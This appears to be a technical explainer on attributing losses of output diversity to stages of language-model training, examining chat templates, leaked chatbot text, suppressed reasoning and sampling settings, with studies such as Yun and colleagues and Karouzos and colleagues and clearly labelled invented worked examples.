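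The experiment shows that a base model can pick up habits from instruction data before any post-training. It also shows why the absence of chat markers from a base model's output is weak evidence about what was in its training data. Ettinger and colleagues responded by removing the chat template and separating the messages with blank lines, so the Olmo 3 base model was trained on plenty of instructions but would not be expected to produce chat markers.

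Some surprising RL results also suggest that models already had abilities credited to RL. Ettinger and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025) for cases where fixing the prompt template improved results more than RL did. They also cite Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues (both 2025) for the finding that when test questions have leaked into mid-training, spurious rewards, which don't track whether an answer is right, can work as well as true ones. Such rewards can't teach a model the right answers, so the model must have had them already. These findings concern accuracy, but a style of answering learned in mid-training could surface during RL in the same way.

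In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that if the right answer is among a base model's 15 most probable guesses, RL can move it to first place. The article adds that DeepSeek's V3 Base may have guessed well partly because its web data included other models' outputs.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of an assistant character in base models, points to a different source. The researchers had instruction-tuned models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor or jester, and recorded their activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the other roles from those for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

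They then ran the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B's responses through its base version and found nearly identical main directions of variation between roles. They also took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions' activations while each base model completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening and steering strength. When pushed towards the assistant end, the models more often described agreeable traits and supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often mentioned spiritual or religious purposes.

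Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters already present in the base model, and that other associations, such as being an AI, come later in post-training. Their study is therefore weak support for the idea that base models are full of leaked chat logs. It can't rule that idea out, because they didn't compare base models trained with and without chatbot text. They also didn't measure how often an unmodified base model answers in the assistant style, or how varied its answers are when it does.

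If human writing alone can give a base model a helpful professional voice, then post-training could bring out that voice even in a base model trained on no chatbot text. Removing chatbot text from the training data would therefore reduce the attribution problem but not eliminate it.

### How this changes the stage ledger

In the earlier invented series, embedding diversity was 0.40 for the base model, 0.20 after SFT and 0.15 after DPO. If it had been 0.50 before mid-training, the total loss measured from that point would be 70% of the starting diversity, up from 62.5%. Mid-training would account for 20 percentage points of that loss, SFT for 40 (down from 50) and DPO for 10 (down from 12.5). SFT's loss would still be four times DPO's, because changing the starting point rescales both by the same factor.

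It's harder to say how much diversity the same SFT would have removed from a model without the earlier narrowing. If SFT halves a model's diversity, it removes 50% with or without the narrowing. But because the examples are fixed, enough SFT may bring any model to about the same level. If that level is 0.20, SFT would have removed 60% of the diversity from a model that started at 0.50. If the base model had already been at 0.20, the same SFT would have appeared to remove no diversity.

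The opposite error can happen when a stage brings out a style that the model learned earlier. Suppose a base model answers in an assistant style with probability $w$ and in some other way the rest of the time. If two assistant-style responses are a distance $a$ apart on average, and any other pair is a distance $b$ apart, the expected embedding diversity is

$$D = w^2 a + (1-w^2)\,b$$

Suppose a post-training stage raises $w$ to 1 and changes nothing else. With invented values of $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.45$, diversity after the stage is 0.10 whatever the base model was like.

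| Base responses in assistant style | Base diversity | Diversity after the stage | Loss attributed to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.436 | 0.10 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.324 | 0.10 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.167 | 0.10 | 40% |

In every row, the assistant-style responses were as similar to each other before the stage as after it. The stage only made the model use that style every time. In the first row, a developer would blame the stage for a 77% loss of diversity and might replace its examples, but any new examples that also trigger the assistant style would have the same effect. To change the outcome, the developer would have to make responses within that style more varied, which may mean changing the mid-training data. In the last row, the same stage appears to cause only about half as much loss, because the base model already used the assistant style most of the time.

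A researcher can check for this by picking out the base model's assistant-style responses and measuring diversity among those alone. If they are about as varied as the responses after SFT, SFT mostly selected an existing style. If they are much more varied, SFT also narrowed that style. The check needs more samples than usual, since only about three of 16 responses from the model in the first row would be in the assistant style.

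Training data can also inflate a base model's scores. Peeperkorn and colleagues note that the WritingPrompts stories could easily have been in the pretraining data of any model they tested, and offer this as a reason for the base models' high MAUVE scores. A base model that partly remembers the human stories would match them well, and some of the drop in MAUVE after post-training would then come from forgetting those stories rather than from a loss of variety.

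No published study appears to have measured diversity before and after mid-training, or to have isolated the effect of chatbot text from the web. The size of the bias is therefore unknown, but it's possible to work out how large the missing loss would have to be. If mid-training removed a fraction $m$ of the earlier diversity, a stage with share $s$ in the published ledger would have a share of $(1-m)s$ in the longer one. The two losses are equal when

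$$m = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

$m$ is about 38% for the 62% loss at Think's SFT and about 28% for the 38% loss at Instruct's SFT. The Olmo 3 base had an average embedding diversity of 0.32, so the checkpoint before mid-training would have needed about 0.52 in the first case or 0.44 in the second.

That seems unlikely for Think. The base model scored 0.54 on story writing, where its diversity was highest, so an average of 0.52 would mean its answers to school mathematics problems and its news summaries were nearly as varied as its stories. A checkpoint that often produced off-topic answers might score that high, but much of the difference would then come from irrelevant text. The figure for Instruct is harder to dismiss.

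The RL-Zero models are some evidence against a large triggering effect, at least for RL. They lost little diversity on average, with Alpaca as a possible exception, even though they started from the same base and Ettinger and colleagues included reasoning traces in mid-training partly to prepare for RL-Zero. SFT is a more likely trigger than RL with automatic checks, because its examples are written in the assistant style.

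### Cleaner baselines and their costs

Several alternatives to the released base model would reveal some of the missing diversity loss. The cost estimates in the table use the training times and the $2 per GPU-hour price that Ettinger and colleagues give for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

| Baseline | Chatbot text from the web | Added instruction data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text from before late 2022 | Very little | Possible | A different and often weaker model |
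| The checkpoint from the end of pretraining | Still present | Absent, unless the developer added some earlier | An unfinished training schedule |
| Two mid-training runs, with and without instruction data | Still present in both | Isolated | About $74,000 for two 100-billion-token runs |
| Two pretraining runs, with and without chatbot text | Isolated | Identical in both | About $2 million for each run |

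Using an older base model is the simplest way to avoid one trained on other models' output. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used OpenAI's davinci-002 because they couldn't rule out that newer base models such as Llama had trained on such output. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared the style of its continuation with the rest of the original.

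In English, davinci-002 did well, especially on a dimension of style where most models failed. But the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models suspected of contamination, came closest to the human texts overall. This suggests that a base model trained on newer data can still write like a person when it has 500 words of human text to follow. The result is weaker evidence about how the model responds to a bare question, which gives it no human style to copy. It is no evidence about how much repeated answers vary, because the benchmark measures average shifts in style.

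EleutherAI's Pythia models, and newer models trained only on historical text, could serve the same purpose. Like davinci-002, however, none of them is the base model for Olmo 3 Think or Qwen 2.5 Instruct, so a difference between an old base and a new post-trained model also reflects size, architecture and everything else in the training data. A model trained only on historical text would also be of little use on a coding test. An early cutoff doesn't rule out instruction data either, since Flan dates from 2021.

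A checkpoint from before mid-training comes from the model lineage being studied, and using it only takes the time to sample from it. The Allen Institute for AI released thousands of intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 2, and Ettinger and colleagues say the same policy applies to Olmo 3. Adding one of these checkpoints to the ledger would allow a separate row for mid-training.

The new row would still combine several changes. During mid-training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. Ettinger and colleagues warn that the learning rate strongly affects how well a model appears to perform partway through pretraining. Developers also add mathematics and code during mid-training. Any of these changes could reduce diversity, so the extra checkpoint can show that diversity fell before post-training, but not that instruction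 data caused the drop.

To isolate the effect of the instruction data, a developer has to finish training the same checkpoint both with and without it. Ettinger and colleagues did this with one of their intermediate mixes, training for 100 billion tokens with the instructions and reasoning traces and for another 100 billion without them. Including the data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. They measured only performance. Sampling 16 responses per prompt from each of the two models would give the first direct estimate of how much diversity this data removes.

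Many research groups could afford a smaller version. In most of their trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues mixed 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. If cost scales with the number of parameters and tokens, a pair of such runs on a 7-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $1,600. The effect might be larger than in the real recipe, because instructions would make up half of the data instead of 6%.

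Researchers have also compared models from separate pretraining runs, though not to measure diversity. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) compares pretraining on raw text with pretraining on the same text plus synthetic instructions and responses. It also checks for leaked test questions and reports that the synthetic pairs added very few. Any diversity experiment would need the same check, since a model that has memorized an answer will repeat it. Both models would also need the same amount of training, because adding the pairs makes the dataset larger.

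In *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT generated text on downstream tasks*, Anand (2023) pretrained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on news articles and another on ChatGPT's versions of them. The two copies showed no significant difference on three language tasks or in gender bias. These results don't show that pretraining on ChatGPT's text preserves diversity, because RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words rather than to write responses, and the tests involved classifying text and finding answers in it.

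Repeating this experiment with a modern text generator would be expensive, and the clean dataset would be hard to build because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, with errors that vary by language and type of site. Keeping only web pages from before late 2022 would remove the need for detectors, but the two models would then also differ in how much their training data covers later events, which could change the variety of their answers to questions about the news.

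## Matching the prompt format across checkpoints

Researchers usually prompt a base model with plain text to continue and a chat model with a request inside the chat template from its fine-tuning. The drop in diversity between the base model and the SFT checkpoint then combines the effect of the training with the effect of the format.

Using one format for both removes that mismatch but can create another, because no format is equally familiar to both models.

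### One request in four formats

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested chat models with the request "Please write a news about a random topic." The table describes that request in three of their formats and in a few-shot version, where finished examples come before the request.

| Format | What the model receives | More familiar to | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | The request alone | Base model | Either model may continue the request instead of answering it |
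| Role-labelled | The word "user" and a colon before the request, "assistant" and a colon after it | Depends on the training data | A base model may go on to write the user's next message |
| Few-shot | Several similar requests, each with a finished news item, and then the request | Base model | Answers may copy the topics or style of the examples |
| Full template | Special tokens that open and close the user's turn around the request, then one that opens the assistant's turn | Chat model | A base model may never have seen the special tokens |

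The full template can also contain instructions. For Qwen2.5, Yun and colleagues' full template includes a system message that states the model's name and describes it as a helpful assistant. Their bare version omits this message, so the Qwen comparison changes the prompt's content as well as its formatting markers.

Researchers disagree about which format is fairer. *LLM DNA* (2025), which predicts from models' outputs whether one model derives from another, recommends leaving out the chat template when comparing chat models with base models, which improved its predictions by 1–3%. But leaving it out may make a chat model easier to match with its base model by hiding some of what fine-tuning changed, which is a drawback when measuring the effect of fine-tuning.

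*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) takes the other approach and gives each RL-trained model and its starting model the same chat template. It doesn't use one template for all four model sizes, because some models would then see a prefix absent from their instruction tuning. The paper calls imposing a single template a "larger and less predictable intervention" than the difference it would remove. Sharing a template within each pair works there because the starting models had apparently already been instruction-tuned.

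In most lineages, the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints were all trained with the same prompt template. Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint is harder, and an error there affects the largest share of the diversity loss in many stage-by-stage breakdowns.

### The template's effect on chat models

Yun and colleagues kept each chat model's weights fixed and changed only the prompt. They tested five models on nine tasks at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For six of the tasks, which covered commonsense questions and stories, they sampled 10 responses to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding diversity. For the other three, they sampled 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, had GPT-4o label each one with its topic, place or title, and measured the entropy of the labels.

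On ROCStory, a story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.192 with the full template and 0.385 with the bare request. The template halved the measured diversity without any change to the weights. The next table gives the share of bare-prompt diversity each model lost with the template. The last column compares mean scores over the six embedding tasks. A negative number means the template increased diversity.

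| Model | CommonGen | WritingPrompts | ROCStory | Six-task mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −7% | 22% | 50% | 30% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 12% | 15% | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23% | 27% | 53% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5% | 23% | 55% | 37% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 10% | 22% | 30% | 27% |

Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, and the bare request gave higher diversity in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The four exceptions are Tulu on travel, Qwen on news and books, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CommonGen, where the model has to write something plausible using a given set of words, such as "hay", "eat" and "horse". Llama's diversity score on CommonGen was 0.288 with the template and 0.269 without it. The template's effect on CommonGen was also small for most of the other models, perhaps because the required words leave less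 room for variety in any format.

The effect was largest on some of the recommendation tasks. Llama's score for book titles was 1.49 with the template and 4.03 without. If the entropies use natural logarithms, that's the difference between about four equally likely titles and about 56. (The paper's formula divides the entropy by its maximum, which would cap the score at 1, so the published figures appear to be undivided entropies.)

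Yun and colleagues tested which part of the template matters by comparing four formats on three of the models and three tasks. The formats were the full template, the bare request, the role-labelled version, and a fake template that keeps the layout but replaces the special tokens with meaningless ones. The bare request gave the most diversity. Role labels gave more than either template but substantially less than the bare request. Removing the special tokens therefore doesn't fully remove the format's effect, since the word "assistant" in ordinary text still narrows the answers.

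The narrowing also appears in the token probabilities. Yun and colleagues measured entropy over the first 50 generated tokens for 128 instructions and found it was lower with the template than without it. Later tokens depend on these early ones, so a story that opens with the same sentence in every sample has fewer ways to continue.

Wording can also have a large effect. In a separate test on a smaller Llama model, Yun and colleagues kept the template and asked for creative answers. Diversity on ROCStory rose only from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the bare request. But asking for creativity gave more diversity than the bare request on travel recommendations, and it cut the score by more than half on book recommendations. A fair comparison between checkpoints therefore needs both the same wording and the same markers.

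Templates may also hide differences between checkpoints. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) sampled 50 responses from each of 14 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time." The models differed more from one another without chat templates. This is weak evidence about how varied one model's answers are, because the comparison is between models, but two checkpoints could look similar with a template and quite different without one.

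The size of the effect varies too much between models and tasks for a standard correction to work. Subtracting 30% from every base reading, for example, would be about right for Llama on average but far too much for Tulu.

### Fine-tuning with and without the template

These results do not show whether chat models produce less diverse output in a template because the markers themselves constrain them or because the models learned to respond narrowly to the markers. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on the Tülu 3 SFT data inside the template and another on the same data as plain instructions, for three epochs each. They then prompted the first model in both formats and the second with bare requests.

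| Fine-tuning format | Prompt format | WritingPrompts diversity | ROCStory diversity | Natural Questions diversity | IFEval accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Template | Bare | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.667 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Plain | Bare | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.716 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| None (base model) | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.18 | 0.26 |

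When each model received the format it had trained on, the plain-tuned model was more diverse than the template-tuned model on eight of the nine tasks, all except book recommendations. The plain-tuned model had about the same IFEval accuracy and did better on GSM8K. SFT without a template can therefore teach a model to follow instructions with less loss of diversity. However, the plain-tuned model scored 0.13 on HumanEval, compared with 0.16 for the template-tuned model in its template and 0.26 for the base model.

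Yun and colleagues say that the plain-tuned model performs on par with the template-tuned model given bare requests. That's a fair description of the results on Natural Questions and WritingPrompts but not on ROCStory, where the bare request raised the template-tuned model's score by 0.109, while the plain-tuned model scored only 0.034 above the template baseline. Much of the extra variety in the short stories may therefore have come from giving the model an unfamiliar prompt rather than from removing a constraint.

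On IFEval and GSM8K, leaving out the template also cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning. With bare prompts, the template-tuned model's IFEval accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.16, slightly below the base model's, and its GSM8K accuracy fell below the base model's too. If leaving out the template also cancels part of the loss of diversity, a comparison made entirely with bare prompts will understate how much SFT changes the model in normal use.

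Extra variety also didn't produce better answers when the model had many attempts. Yun and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 805 questions and had a reward model choose the best. The full template beat the bare request at every number of samples. The model tuned on plain text did even better than the one tuned with the template, so plain text alone doesn't explain the poor result for bare requests.

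Prompting with a template chosen at random from several gave an IFEval accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the standard template used in training. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that IFEval performance depends on matching the training and prompt formats. Diversity, however, was similar with the random and standard templates on most tasks. Mixing unformatted text into a third of the training data also helped only a little.

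The study shows that format can change a chat model's diversity by as much as published estimates for a whole training stage. It can't be used to rank stages, because Yun and colleagues reported the base model's accuracy but not its diversity. Tulu-3-8B-SFT comes from a known stage, but the tests include neither the model before it nor a DPO checkpoint after it. Even the retraining experiment shows only that one way of formatting the data left more diversity than the other, not how much SFT removed.

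Prompting the plain-tuned model with the template, as a fifth condition, would make the mechanism clearer. If its diversity stayed high, the narrow response to the markers would come from SFT on templated data. If its diversity fell, the template would be narrowing the answers even though it hadn't appeared in that model's fine-tuning.

### Suppressing the reasoning in Olmo 3 Think

Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format when they suppressed the Think models' reasoning. They began each response with an empty reasoning block so that the model would answer directly, as the Instruct models do.

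The April 2026 version of the paper reports that removing the model's reasoning left answer diversity unchanged, with no recovery on any combination of task and stage. This fits the average over 12 of the 15 tasks well, since the final Think model scored 0.118 both with and without its reasoning. Small gains on some of these tasks, including story writing and IFEval, offset losses on others, including HumanEval.

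The paper's own results for the three summarization tasks contradict the claim.

| Task | Reasoning | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Final win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Written out | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.161 | 38% |
| TL;DR | Suppressed | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.344 | 0.323 | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Written out | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 98% |
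| CNN/DailyMail | Suppressed | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.176 | 0.220 | 50% |
| XSum | Written out | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 96% |
| XSum | Suppressed | 0.451 | 0.202 | 0.130 | 0.167 | 74% |

Without the reasoning, the final model's embedding diversity doubled on TL;DR and more than doubled on CNN/DailyMail. Removing the reasoning also changes which stage appears responsible for most of the loss, even though the checkpoints are the same. On CNN/DailyMail, SFT accounts for a 70% loss and DPO for 8% when the model writes out its reasoning. When it doesn't, SFT accounts for 11% and DPO for 26%, and RL regains 16%.

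The increase in diversity came with a sharp drop in quality, so it has two plausible explanations. The reasoning may have been narrowing the summaries, so that removing it restored variety that the weights still allowed. Or the model may have failed without its usual reasoning and written bad summaries that differed from one another.

TL;DR fits the second reading better. Without its reasoning, the final model won against the reference summary only 13% of the time, half as often as the base model. XSum is better evidence for a real effect of format, because the win rate stayed at 74%, far above the base model's 27%, while diversity rose from 0.092 to 0.167. But the model regained only about a fifth of the diversity it had lost since the base model, and the extra bad summaries could account for some of that. Measuring diversity among only the acceptable summaries would distinguish the two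 readings.

The scores may also include some reasoning. They leave out only the text inside the reasoning block, so if a model with an empty block sometimes reasoned in its visible answer, that reasoning would be scored as part of the summary. Checking the lengths of the summaries and reading a few dozen of them would show whether this happened.

The paper's conclusion is therefore too strong for summarization, but the test does support the narrower claim that, on most tasks, Think's low diversity doesn't depend on writing out the reasoning. Even on those tasks, the test doesn't rule out an effect of the chat template, because Karouzos and colleagues changed only the reasoning block. They also describe the empty block as an out-of-distribution intervention, but it is normal for some models. The published template for the two larger models in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*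 includes an empty thought block when thinking mode is off, so leaving it out would be unusual for them.

The paper names the software that generated the responses but doesn't state the prompt or template setting for each checkpoint, including the base model. This omission matters most for Instruct, where the diversity losses attributed to SFT and DPO would be equal if the base model's measured diversity were 15% lower. The smallest average template effect in Yun and colleagues' tests was 18%, for the Tulu SFT checkpoint. If the Olmo 3 base model received bare requests, the later checkpoints received the template, and the template had a similar effect on them, then DPO would show the largest loss when every checkpoint was given bare requests.

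That calculation applies an effect measured on different models at a higher temperature, so it justifies rerunning the comparison but not correcting the published figures. The result for Think is more secure, because the base model's measured diversity would have to fall by 58% before SFT stopped accounting for the largest loss, and the largest average effect in Yun and colleagues' tests was 42%.

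### Examples and openings for base models

Researchers can also try to get assistant-like answers from a base model without a template, by showing it examples of the task or writing the first words of its answer. Either method makes it less likely that the base model's diversity comes from text that doesn't answer the request.

Peeperkorn and colleagues used human-written story openings in two prompt formats. In the plain prompt, each opening followed the words "The story is as follows:". In the chat version, they replaced those words with the instruction "Write a story" and applied the model's chat template, but kept the opening. All five instruction-tuned models were less diverse than their base models even with the same plain prompt, and the chat template typically reduced diversity further.

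This is better evidence that post-training itself reduces diversity than a comparison in which each model gets its usual format. But Peeperkorn and colleagues didn't test the base models with the template, so their results don't show whether the template reduces diversity in a model that was never trained on it. The extra drop in diversity in the chat version also includes any effect of the changed instruction.

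They decided against few-shot prompts because the examples introduce variation of their own. A base model shown only ghost stories, for instance, may write 16 ghost stories and look less diverse than it is, while examples from many genres may make it look more diverse. One solution is to give every checkpoint the same several sets of examples and report how much the results vary between sets.

Even well-chosen examples can lower diversity simply by giving the model more to go on. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) expects more informative prompts to make a model more confident about its output. The paper measures this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. For a response of $N$ tokens, with $H_t$ for the entropy of the model's predictions at token $t$, it is

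$$BF = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

The researchers average this over sampled responses and then over prompts. A branching factor of 1 means the model has effectively one choice at every step, and a factor of 4 means it has about as much freedom as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes this work as a chapter, reports that base models begin with many possible outputs, while alignment concentrates probability heavily early in a response. This fits the low early entropy that Yun and colleagues found with chat templates.

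An average over the whole response can make early narrowing look minor. In an invented example, a base model has eight equally likely choices for each of its first 10 tokens and two for each of the next 90, which gives a branching factor of about 2.3. If a later stage fixes the first 10 tokens and changes nothing else, the branching factor falls only to about 1.9, but all 16 sampled stories now begin with the same sentence. The small drop in the average probably understates how noticeable this would be to a reader.

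To locate this kind of loss, a researcher could take typical openings from the SFT checkpoint's answers, have both the SFT checkpoint and the base model continue from them, and measure diversity only in the continuations. Including the openings would distort the score, since a shared opening makes responses look alike and different openings make them look varied. If the two checkpoints' continuations are similarly varied, SFT mostly changed how answers begin. If the base model's are much more varied, SFT also narrowed what comes later.

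The test also needs a control with openings of the same length taken from ordinary human text. If these reduce the base model's diversity just as much, the reduction comes from supplying any opening, not from the assistant style.

### Every checkpoint under every format

A crossed design tests every checkpoint in every format. With a base model and one chat model, this gives four combinations, because each model is tested with a plain prompt and with the chat template. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used all four to compare how models make decisions. It began every answer with the same fragment of structured text so that even a base model would complete it with a decision. Its main comparison used each model's normal format, and the other two combinations served as controls. *As a Language Model* (2026) also switched the template on and off for base and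 instruction-tuned models, to study how they refer to themselves.

The diversity studies cover only some combinations of checkpoint and prompt format. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the base model with bare prompts and the later checkpoints with the chat template. Yun and colleagues measured diversity only for chat models, and Peeperkorn and colleagues did not test the base model with the template.

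In the next table, invented checkpoints go through SFT and then DPO. The three scores in each row use one format.

| Format | Base | After SFT | After DPO | SFT share | DPO share | Stage with the larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 15% | 35% | DPO |
| Few-shot | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 23% | 23% | Equal |
| Full template | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 53% | 8% | SFT |

A study that used bare prompts throughout would attribute most of the diversity loss to DPO, and one that used the template throughout would attribute most of it to SFT. Each result would be correct for its own format. A study that used bare prompts for the base model and the template for the later checkpoints would also attribute most of the loss (55%) to SFT.

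The crossed results make it possible to examine that mixed comparison more closely. With $B$ for the base model and $S$ for the SFT checkpoint, the measured drop is

$$D(B,\text{bare}) - D(S,\text{template}) = \underbrace{D(B,\text{bare}) - D(S,\text{bare})}_{\text{training, with bare prompts}} + \underbrace{D(S,\text{bare}) - D(S,\text{template})}_{\text{template, after SFT}}$$

In the invented data, the drop is 0.22. Adding training first attributes 0.06 of it to training and 0.16 to the template. Adding the template first is equally valid, and in that order the base model loses only 0.02 from the template and another 0.20 from training. The two splits differ because 0.14 of the drop appears only when the model has gone through SFT and also receives the template.

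Attributing that 0.14 to either SFT or the template alone would be arbitrary, because SFT made the model sensitive to the template and the narrowing appears only when the template is present. The full loss matters to someone choosing a chat model that will always run inside its template. A developer trying to reduce the loss needs the separate figures, because they suggest trying different formatting in the SFT data before replacing the examples.

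Evaluators should also check how many responses answer the request for each combination of checkpoint and prompt format. If a third of the base model's responses to the chat template are fragments of an imagined conversation, its diversity score includes the differences between those fragments. Reporting the share of usable answers next to each diversity score would let readers spot such cases. If one checkpoint rarely answers the request in a given format, that format is a poor basis for attributing diversity loss to training stages, even if every checkpoint received the same text.

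The full design is feasible for models of this size. At the sample sizes in Karouzos and colleagues' study, the seven base, Think and Instruct checkpoints would need about 3.4 million responses across four formats. Using 100 prompts per task instead of about 500 reduces the total to 672,000, which is fewer than the study's original settings require for the same checkpoints in a single format. That should be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the invented table, but not a difference of a few percentage points. If the stage that causes the most loss changes with the format, the claim should name the format, as in "SFT caused most of the loss under the chat template."

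## Matching the sampling settings across checkpoints

Two checkpoints given the same prompt can still differ in measured diversity because of the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Kirk et al., Peeperkorn et al., and Karouzos et al. each used a single temperature for all the checkpoints they compared. This keeps the settings equal, but training can change how much a given temperature narrows a model's output.

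### Equal temperatures with unequal effects

Before each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of sampling that token is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ is the same as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore favours tokens that were already likely.

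Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, these become about 0.66, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.05. The effective number of options, which is the exponential of the entropy, falls from 3.35 to 2.60, although the weights have not changed.

Training can have exactly the same effect. If a stage multiplies every logit by a constant $c$, the new model at temperature 1 has the same probabilities as the old one at temperature $1/c$. In the next table, a hypothetical stage multiplies the example logits by 1.67, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6.

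| Temperatures | Options before the stage | Options after the stage | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for both | 3.35 | 2.60 | 22% |
| 0.6 for both | 2.60 | 1.74 | 33% |
| 1.0 before, 1.67 after | 3.35 | 3.35 | 0% |

All three rows are correct. The first two use equal temperatures but give different sizes for the loss, so a stage's share of the loss can depend on which temperature the researcher chose. The last row shows that anyone who can raise the temperature can undo this loss completely. Someone using a product with a fixed temperature can't, so the loss still matters to them. But it differs from a loss that remains at every temperature, and a developer might fix it without retraining.

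### Top-p, top-k and repetition penalties

Researchers often combine temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of $p$, or with top-k sampling, which keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Software usually applies the temperature first, so lowering it also changes which tokens top-p keeps.

The table gives the effective number of options for two invented distributions. The last two columns use the settings that Karouzos and colleagues compared for the Olmo 3 base model.

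| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Temperature 1.0, no cut-off | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 3.35 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| One token at 0.30 and 70 tokens at 0.01 each | 36 | 16.3 | 2.8 |

For the first distribution, temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 leaves more variety than temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7, because it removes only one of the four tokens instead of two. For the second, the lower temperature reduces the probability of the many unlikely tokens so much that the looser cut-off adds little variety. Temperature alone therefore doesn't determine which of two settings is narrower, and the narrower setting can differ between a short factual reply and the opening of a story.

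Top-k also affects the two distributions differently. With a top-k of 20 at temperature 1, the first doesn't change, while the second drops from 36 effective options to about 6. If a base model spreads its probability over many tokens and the SFT checkpoint concentrates on a few, the same top-k will remove much more from the base model and make the diversity loss at SFT look smaller.

A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. This makes a single response less repetitive but doesn't necessarily make several responses differ from one another. Base models are more likely than chat models to repeat themselves, so the same penalty may change their output more. The penalty also has a larger effect at low temperatures if the software applies it before dividing the logits by the temperature.

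Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, avoided these interactions by turning off top-p, top-k and repetition penalties. This works well for studying how training changed a model's probabilities, but a base model at temperature 1 will then occasionally produce a very unlikely token, which can derail a long answer.

### The settings check for Olmo 3

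Karouzos and colleagues tested their shared settings, temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, by also sampling the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Embedding diversity averaged over the 15 tasks was 11% lower at the shared settings than at the recommended ones. They call this modest compared with the 62% loss at Think's SFT and conclude that the temperature difference does not explain the diversity gaps in their study.

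The changes behind the average vary widely by task. On the programming task MBPP, embedding diversity fell by 32%, from 0.431 to 0.291. On TruthfulQA it fell by 22%, and on WildBench by only 4%. On CNN/DailyMail it rose by 10%, although the variety of wording fell by 16%. The looser top-p could explain why embedding diversity rose there despite the lower temperature, as in the four-token example.

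To see roughly how much the choice of sampling settings matters, one can combine the published scores for the later checkpoints with the base model's score at its recommended settings.

| Average over 15 tasks | Base at the shared settings | Base at its recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Lost at Think SFT | 62% | 66% |
| Lost at Instruct SFT | 38% | 44% |
| Lost at Instruct DPO | 23% | 21% |
| Retained by RL-Zero | 93% | 82% |

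The large losses change little, but the loss from RL alone more than doubles, from 7% to about 18%, because an 11% change in the baseline is large compared with a 7% loss. On XSum, the stage with the largest loss in the Instruct lineage also changes from DPO to SFT.

The shared settings lowered the base model's score, so they didn't create Think's loss at SFT by inflating that score. The check leaves two other questions open.

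The effect of temperature alone is unclear because Karouzos and colleagues changed two settings at once. They lowered the temperature, which narrows the output, and raised top-p, which widens it. The 11% is the net result, so the separate effects could be larger. Sampling the base model at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.95, and at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.7, would separate them.

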